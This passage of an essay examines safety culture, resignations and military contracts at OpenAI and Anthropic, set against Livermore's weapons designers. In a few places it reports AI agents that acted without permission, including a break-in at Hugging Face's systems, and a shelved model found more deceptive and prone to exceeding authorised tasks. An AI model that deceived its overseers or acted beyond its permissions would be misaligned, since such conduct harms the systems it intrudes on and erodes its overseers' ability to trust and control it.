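Product launches are a better analogue of the nuclear test. They happen repeatedly, bring many teams together, end in a public success or failure, and build confidence. French-Owen helped to build Codex, a coding tool, in a seven-week sprint that often kept him at work until midnight. OpenAI calls its method "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026, objected that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the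 Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reprints parts of his Atlantic essay.

Unlike a nuclear test, a launch also shows how the product works in the world, because millions of people use it and some complain. But OpenAI learns this way only about harms it can see and that somebody reports.

### A mission for all humanity

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Big Think, summarising Hao's account, writes that no one in the dispute questioned the founding goal. The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI needed private capital to reach AGI or whether private capital would get in the way.

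A goal this large can change how smaller decisions look. If the future of humanity depends on who builds AGI, a contract or an advertisement matters mainly because it brings the company money or allies, and the people it might harm are few compared with everyone who will ever benefit. Altman's defence of the company's 2026 deal with the Pentagon partly followed this pattern, since he argued that good relations between the government and AI companies would be "critical over the next couple of years".

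The reasoning has some merit, since someone who sincerely expects AGI within a few years should care a great deal about how it arrives. But the promised benefit lies in the future, so its absence can't yet be evidence against any decision made for its sake. Livermore's designers could at least point to each year without a nuclear war. The mission is also little help in making decisions, because both sides of the 2023 dispute could appeal to it, and so can employees who think the company is reckless.

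The mission also did not stop staff from working on present dangers. French-Owen saw more effort going into practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than into theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power. He worked on a product, so he may have seen less of the theoretical work, but his account still indicates that staff did not think only about the distant future.

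### Harms with a test and uses without one

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's main set of rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Staff test each leading model for these capabilities. If a model reaches the "high" level in any of them, it needs safeguards before release, and at the "critical" level it also needs them during development. The framework is meant to address severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

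OpenAI also has investigators who look for abuse by users. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts, apparently from China, whose users had worked on a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. So the company did pay attention to surveillance as a downstream use when a hostile government seemed to be behind it. A researcher in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues worried about AI "in the wrong hands", and much of OpenAI's safety work deals with that problem.

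OpenAI relies mainly on usage policies and contracts to limit what lawful customers do with its models, and these are easier to change than the result of a test. Until January 2024 its policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones, and some staff objected in internal messages. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply classified networks. Each step made the next one look smaller. That could be normalization, or OpenAI's leaders could have decided early on that military work was right and expanded it when they could.

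The strongest evidence that OpenAI takes some harms seriously is its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The News International reported that OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about agents that had acted without permission (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

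Shelving a finished model is expensive for a company racing its competitors, so this was more than public relations. OpenAI was also more cautious because it had been embarrassed when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the tests examined how the model behaved, so a model that never lied or exceeded its instructions would pass even if someone was using it to plan an air strike. Such a model would be safer in a military system than a deceptive one, but the tests would not show whether anyone should sell it for that purpose.

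### What leavers had to sign

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was worth millions of dollars. Piper later published company documents in which OpenAI threatened to cancel the shares of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days. Some departing employees had only seven days to consider the papers.

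Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He believed he was giving up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times valued the shares at roughly $1.7 million.

The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have existed, and that he was embarrassed because he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published documents he had signed that gave the company this power. The signature does not prove that he lied, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading them closely, but it does make ignorance a poor excuse. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, released most of them from the promise and removed the clause from its standard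 papers, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

The threat seems to have worked without being carried out, since hardly anyone had openly criticised the company after leaving. Some people distrusted the reversal. Gwern, a pseudonymous commentator, wrote that as of July 2025 OpenAI still had the power to stop former employees from selling their shares, and most of them cannot spend the money until they sell.

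### From two resignations to a "right to warn"

Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its superalignment team together, resigned in the same week in May 2024. The team was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was much more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

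On 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their promises, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, had earlier written *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* to correct what Hilton saw as unfair criticism of the company. The letter asked AI companies to:

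- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using people's earned pay to punish it;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

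It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many risks from AI were not yet regulated. The risks it listed ranged from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, but it did not mention sales to armies.

The timing fits the idea that pay had kept people quiet, although Leike's resignation and the press coverage may also have encouraged them to speak. Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. The company said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, in which it promised not to retaliate and confirmed that staff may go to regulators. The policy granted part of what the letter had asked for, but it did not give staff an independent technical body to report to or protect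 those who publish confidential information as a last resort.

Two years later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and "the trust essential to our work", but not what they had shared. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He is right, because a company has to protect its model designs, but if the three passed on evidence of danger after failing to be heard inside the company, they did roughly what the letter was meant to protect. The remaining staff don't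 know which kind of information it was, so they have good reason to be careful about sharing either.

### The Pentagon deal

In late February 2026, many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon "all lawful uses" terms, and Altman also spoke in support of Anthropic's position. On Friday 27 February, he told a staff meeting that OpenAI might reach its own agreement with the Pentagon. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that the deal followed within hours.

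The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it had kept its red lines and would enforce them partly by technical means, such as a program that checks what military users type and blocks requests that cross those lines. It would run the models only in the cloud, which would keep them off drones and other devices.

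Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing", as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Another research scientist, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote, "I personally don't think this deal was worth it," according to The American Bazaar (2026). Other staff asked for independent lawyers to review the contract, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. These people had read the terms closely and criticised them under their own names while still employed, which would have been hard to imagine at Livermore.

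Their main worry was surveillance based on location records and similar data that the government can lawfully buy. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said on the Saturday that the company could not stop an agency from buying such data. By Monday it had agreed with the Pentagon on new wording, which says its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says this covers data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

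The amendment is the clearest case at either Google or OpenAI of protest changing the terms of a military contract. Its "shall not" is firmer than the "should not" that Google accepted two months later. But "intentionally" could still allow an analyst to collect Americans' records while looking for foreigners, and the new wording left out autonomous weapons. Staff share the credit with users, who were deleting ChatGPT that same weekend as Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. French-Owen had noticed that OpenAI pays close attention to what people write about it on social media, and Google had far less to fear from angry chatbot users.

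Altman admitted the deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy", but defended it as an attempt to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. He also said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government. At a staff meeting on the Tuesday, he told employees that they might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." A source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reported the remark.

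An employee can accept that and still want to know how the models are used in war, if only to decide whether to keep working on them. If an officer used an OpenAI model to rank buildings in Iran as targets and personally approved each strike, none of the company's red lines would apply. Staff who take Altman's remark seriously may stop asking about such uses, although he told them only that they had no veto.

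Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March. Oreskovic (2026) describes her as the leader of hardware and robotics operations teams, and The Decoder (2026) says she was not a researcher. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She accepted that AI had an important role in national security, so she was objecting to how quickly OpenAI had decided. OpenAI answered that the agreement created "a workable path" for responsible national security uses and made its red lines clear.

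### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape safety policies and the pricing of its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises her essay in the New York Times. She worried that advertising based on what people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run.

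OpenAI defended advertisements as a way to pay for free access. It promised to label them, to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and not to sell conversations to advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but feared that later ones would not, because the company would come to depend on the revenue. This prediction of normalization will take years to test.

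Hitzig's job included pricing, so she was unusually close to the decision about advertising. An engineer who made ChatGPT respond more sympathetically would have made the conversations more valuable to advertisers without taking part in that decision.

### Fear of the next model, objections to the present one

Leike and Kokotajlo left because they feared what future systems might do, while Hitzig and Kalinowski objected to decisions about systems that people were already using. Suchir Balaji, whose departure Fortune (2024) covered, also objected to a current practice. He had concluded that OpenAI was breaking copyright law by training on other people's work. Gizmodo praised Hitzig for warning of something "real and imminent" instead of a vague crisis. That is a little unfair to the others, because a danger can be serious before anyone can describe it exactly.

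The two groups need different things from the company. People who fear the next model can ask for more computing power for safety research, a stricter test or a delay, all of which researchers know how to provide, while people who object to a customer are asking the company to turn down money. OpenAI did both to some extent in 2026, when it shelved a model and narrowed a contract, but it kept the customer.

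Robinson worries mainly about future systems, though he also cited the break-in at Hugging Face. He compared frontier labs unfavourably with nuclear power plants and busy airports, where layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security, bringing in more outside evaluators and holding back models when it needed to slow down. Critics online suggested that people who resign for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they have sold. Robinson also admitted in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm. Neither point shows that he was wrong, but having savings makes it easier to speak frankly, which again fits the idea that pay keeps others quiet.

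He considered whether he should have stayed to fight for change. He and his colleagues, he wrote, were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Lack of time could keep people from thinking about uses even if nobody discouraged them and they had no shares to lose. Time pressure would affect objections to customers more than fear of new models, because safety tests are part of preparing a launch, so somebody has to make time for them. The Pentagon deal went from a staff meeting to an agreement within hours, and no one has reported any review at OpenAI that could have delayed it the way alignment tests delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

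## Anthropic: building a technology its staff think dangerous

In 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Two years later the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent several weeks at Anthropic's San Francisco office while its 160 staff prepared to release a new version of Claude. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) reports that one employee often had trouble falling asleep because of worries about AI. Another predicted over lunch a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within ten years. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and a history of that project was popular in the office.

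Staff at Anthropic routinely talked about their fears of AI, whereas the weapons designers at Livermore told Gusterson that of course they had no nightmares about nuclear war. Newcomers to Anthropic seem to have picked up the fear. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that many people arrived sceptical about long-term dangers and grew worried once they saw how fast the models were improving. Few accounts describe a frontier lab changing what its recruits pay attention to, and this one comes from a co-founder who credits the models rather than colleagues. Selection also mattered, since many early employees were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and that worried about AI before most people did.

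By 2025 staff were also having a good deal of fun. *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 New Yorker portrait by Lewis-Kraus, describes an office with no sign outside, where outsiders could visit only two of the ten floors and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. He writes that everyone at Anthropic gossips about Claude, whereas employees of other technology companies gossip about their executives. In one experiment Claude ran a small shop in the lunchroom. Staff asked it for medieval weapons, which it refused to stock, and for one-inch cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, which it sold at a loss after staff invented discount codes. The cubes ended up on almost every desk. Anthropic bans nearly all branded merchandise, so the cubes, whose meaning only colleagues would understand, may have taken its place as a sign of belonging to the company.

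The game also trained people to watch how Claude behaves, including when it gets confused or tricked. An engineer can become very good at this without growing more curious about what customers do with Claude when it behaves perfectly.

### The case for building it anyway

Anthropic's founders first considered doing safety research on other companies' models, but soon decided they needed powerful models of their own, which meant raising hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei gave Roose three reasons for building them. First, researchers cannot learn how the most advanced models fail without having one, and a lab that solved every safety problem but released nothing would leave the public using less safe models. Second, some discoveries make models both more dangerous and easier to control, because a model that understands language well can also detect when it is breaking its own rules. Third,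 if every conscientious person refused to build AI, only people without those concerns would build it. Ben Mann, another co-founder, hoped for a "safety race" in which rivals would compete to have the safest model.

All of this assumes that somebody will soon build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. The company's history gives that some support. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but kept it from the public because employees feared misuse, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT months later.

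Livermore's designers reasoned similarly that the Soviet Union would have nuclear weapons whatever they did, so a responsible country should have them too. In both places people accept a danger now to prevent a worse one, and years without a disaster are no better proof that this reasoning is right at Anthropic than they were at Livermore.

Beyond that, the two arguments differ. Livermore's designers expected nobody to use their weapons, but Anthropic's plan depends on people using its models, because sales pay for the research and give the company its influence. Deterrence also has a stopping point, at least in theory, because another thousand warheads add little once each side can retaliate. A lab that wants to shape the most advanced AI has to build the next model whenever a rival does. Anthropic's founders also added a competitor to the race that worried them when they left OpenAI to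 do the job more carefully, whereas the Soviet bomb programme was not founded by former Livermore staff.

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who really believed in the existential risk should stop building more advanced models. Roose himself doubted whether Anthropic's motives would stay pure under competition, since the founders thought OpenAI's motives had not. Daniela Amodei, the president, has said that none of the founders wanted to start a company. Lewis-Kraus notes, however, that Anthropic was recently valued at $350 billion, and it has since gone public.

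The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* takes the objection further, arguing that even if a lab wanted to stop, its staff would leave for competitors, its investors would sue and China would carry on. If that is right, it damages Anthropic's case more than a charge of hypocrisy would. Putting careful people in charge helps only if they can sometimes act differently from careless ones, and a company that can never hold back will build much the same technology as a careless company would, on much the same schedule.

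In Anthropic's favour, a company's refusals matter only if it makes something people want. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had trained models the Pentagon wanted to use, whereas a philosopher who had never trained a model would have had nothing to withhold.

### Two red lines and a Friday deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had special versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for these customers permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans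 and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" terms. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. From December to March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war without people, since a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He insisted that he was drawing on knowledge of how the models behave, not second-guessing the military's expertise.

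Technical framing usually keeps awkward subjects out of a discussion, but here, as with Ray Kidder's report on ageing warheads, it let someone raise one. Anthropic also had a moral reason, and told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from anyone connected with the department, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national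 security and the other as essential to it.

On Thursday Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

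Google and OpenAI employees had to petition their leaders to hold these lines, whereas Anthropic's chief executive had already done it. In a memo to employees, later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and said that Anthropic was suffering partly for keeping its red lines. Employees learn from a message like this that they work for the lab that refused. Anthropic had in fact refused, and it told the court that the resulting ban could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

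The refusal is the best evidence so far for the justification, since careful people used a strong position to do something their rivals would not. It had less effect on the Pentagon, which signed with OpenAI that night and with Google two months later. OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance within days, after Anthropic made the subject front-page news, which may be an example of Mann's safety race.

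### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two laws for the label, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law in question defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage a military system. Michael had warned that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. When it emerged that Anthropic has no access to the models once the Pentagon is running them, the government's lawyers argued instead that it might poison a future version. They conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model. The District Court found that the government's remaining objection was a loss of "trust", caused by Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment.

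On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk under the second law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the label "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

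The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

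Katsas's worry has some basis. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company chooses, and a company with strong views about uses could build those views into the product. But by the same reasoning, a lab's interest in how its technology is used counts against it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's complaint that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Managers at other labs can reach the same conclusion whatever the full court decides.

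### Who should set the limits

The government's case is stronger than its insults suggest. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael testified that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. Nobody defending a city from missiles would want to depend on getting approval by phone. And if suppliers may set conditions, another supplier might have worse judgement than Amodei, or object to a war that most voters support.

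Much of this argument concerns who commands an operation, and Anthropic never claimed that authority. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. A company that declines to supply an operation has not vetoed it. The case is harder when the army already relies on the company's product, which is why Thayer stresses embedding. However, Anthropic's two limits were in the contract from the start, and they applied while the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance.

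Congress is also an elected authority, and part of Amodei's point was that it had not yet written the rules for this kind of surveillance. The limits seem popular. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,200 American adults in which 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and 76% were concerned about AI surveillance of citizens. But the nonprofit behind the survey campaigns for such limits, and few people would agree to leave killing entirely to machines. The answers also don't settle whether a company should impose the limits when the government has not.

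### Claude in the Iran war

Claude was still running inside Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, when the strikes on Iran began the morning after Trump's order. Neither Anthropic's red lines nor OpenAI's applied to a strike that an officer had approved.

Speaking to Bloomberg in June about the school in Minab, Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played, but the principle that "a human makes the final decision" was, he thought, "obeyed here". The Next Web objects that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. Amodei may have been making a reasonable guess based on how Maven is supposed to work.

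A human decision can also mean very little. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Officers surely worked in parallel and had prepared many targets beforehand, so this rate doesn't show how long they spent on each one. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, worried that commanders would use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones. Manson and Chang quote him as asking, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

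Nobody outside the government knows whether Claude played any part in the Minab strike. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites reports from March that outdated targeting data may have caused it. Even Karen Hao told Science Friday that it was unclear whether AI was to blame and that American officials thought it unlikely. In June, according to Amnesty International USA, a Senate committee voted to restrict Hegseth's travel money until he released the investigation.

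Anthropic's leaders had spent months thinking about military uses, and gave them far more attention than Google or OpenAI are reported to have done before signing. But they could not see any of those uses. The District Court found that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic controlled only the list of permitted categories. Once a use falls into a permitted category, the company has nothing further to examine, so its answer to a question about dead children is that its policy was not violated. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing", but he had no way of finding out more, and under the company's rule he did not need to.

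Whether this resembles the arms dealer who preferred not to know depends partly on whether Anthropic ever asked, and it seems that someone there did. Before the label, an unnamed Anthropic executive raised questions with a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an earlier operation. The record does not show whether the worry was moral, legal or about Claude's competence, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's memorandum still listed the episode among the reasons for calling the company a threat. Asking therefore had consequences for Anthropic, which sets it apart from the arms dealer. But long before anyone threatened it, Anthropic had agreed to supply a customer it could not observe, and it could have taken that ignorance into account when deciding whether to sell.

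### The people who left and the people who agreed with them

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a product or a customer.

Jacob Coxon was more specific when he left in September. He had worked on training methods for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would behave as responsibly. Coxon was criticizing Anthropic for the same reasoning the company uses to justify its work. He agreed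 with the company that AI might kill everyone, and rejected only its conclusion that it should therefore hurry.

Coxon's departure was unusual because of how people who stayed responded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

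Livermore gave its staff nowhere to discuss their doubts together, and a manager at Google kept Nimbus off a team meeting's agenda. Anthropic, by contrast, evidently lets its senior researchers say publicly that its product might end the world. This tolerance deserves some credit, but a company can more easily tolerate a doubt that its founders share. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also reports that the labs treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders just before selling shares to the public.

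Anthropic co-founders also signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Fortune (2026). Founders who believe they cannot safely slow down alone would naturally ask a government to slow everyone down, but founders who only wanted to look careful would sign the statement too.

In November more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a sharper disagreement. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said that executives had lost touch with the danger, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These accounts are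 hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority, unless senior people are more concerned but less willing to act, or Marks and the anonymous employees had different senior people in mind. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

### What the talk of catastrophe does

A lab should find it easier to stop if everyone there expects disaster. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and later took months over Claude 2, partly because its testers kept finding new dangers. In 2026 it took steps to pause training after its models had acted without permission on outside systems. But OpenAI also paused, and shelved a finished model, even though Coxon thought its staff had never absorbed the stakes. An embarrassing break-in seems to have restrained both companies about equally,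 regardless of how their staff talked about the risks. The 2022 decision is the only one of these in which Anthropic stopped while a competitor went ahead, and Anthropic released its own chatbot within months of ChatGPT's release.

Fear can also become reassuring. Mann, the least worried person Roose met, explained that "we're quite aware of all the things that can and do go wrong", and had built protections he was proud of. If staff treat awareness as a safeguard, each frank conversation about extinction makes the next model feel a little safer. The 20% pessimist at lunch went back to work, presumably thinking that someone that worried should be involved. Gusterson and Cohn both grew calmer among the people they studied. So did Roose, who came because a chatbot had frightened him and after several weeks found Anthropic's anxiety reassuring.

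For most of those who stay, talking openly about the danger appears to do more to make the work bearable than to slow it. It lets them keep both their standards and their jobs, because they have come to see building the technology as the responsible response to their fear of it. Livermore's weapons designers also made their work bearable, but by thinking less about the danger. None of this shows that the fear at Anthropic is insincere, and people who lie awake over it are not using it to calm themselves.

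### Future dangers and present ones

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that the focus on existential risk has drawn attention away from harms that exist today. "If you look at the use of AI in military tech," she told the Associated Press, "these systems are already used to kill people." She thinks companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance or war.

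Anthropic's red lines answer the simplest version of this complaint well. Its leaders gave up a great deal of money over surveillance and weapons, and fear of future AI seems to have helped them make that choice. Someone who spends years imagining how AI could entrench a dictatorship is well prepared to notice a surveillance clause, and Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in an essay that January.

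The lines also match that fear. They cover machines that kill without human involvement and a state that watches everyone, both familiar from scenarios of catastrophe. They do not cover an army that uses Claude to pick targets faster while officers sign off, which is what was happening. This could have been a blind spot or, equally, a considered view, since Amodei supports a stronger American military and has said why. The pattern is clearer among the staff. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and the July signatories all wrote about superintelligence and its pace. Several people resigned from Google over a Pentagon contract, but no one is reported to have left Anthropic over Maven. Anthropic's staff may have felt that their company had already taken a stand.

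Anthropic does have a societal impacts team, which studies what people already do with Claude and how it changes their work, opinions and habits. The team had nine members in December 2025, according to The Verge, at a company of more than 2,000. It helped build Clio, a program that strips personal details from large numbers of conversations and groups them by topic, so that researchers can see uses they hadn't thought to look for. Anthropic once used Clio to find and remove a network of accounts that were producing spam, though none of their conversations looked suspicious individually.

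The nine-person team can find a pattern, publish it, and give colleagues a reason to ban an account or retrain a model, but nothing reported about the team suggests that it can turn down a customer. It could still do a lot with a tool like Clio, which shows how people use AI, something most AI researchers can't see. However, Clio works only on conversations that Anthropic holds, and those don't include the Pentagon's.
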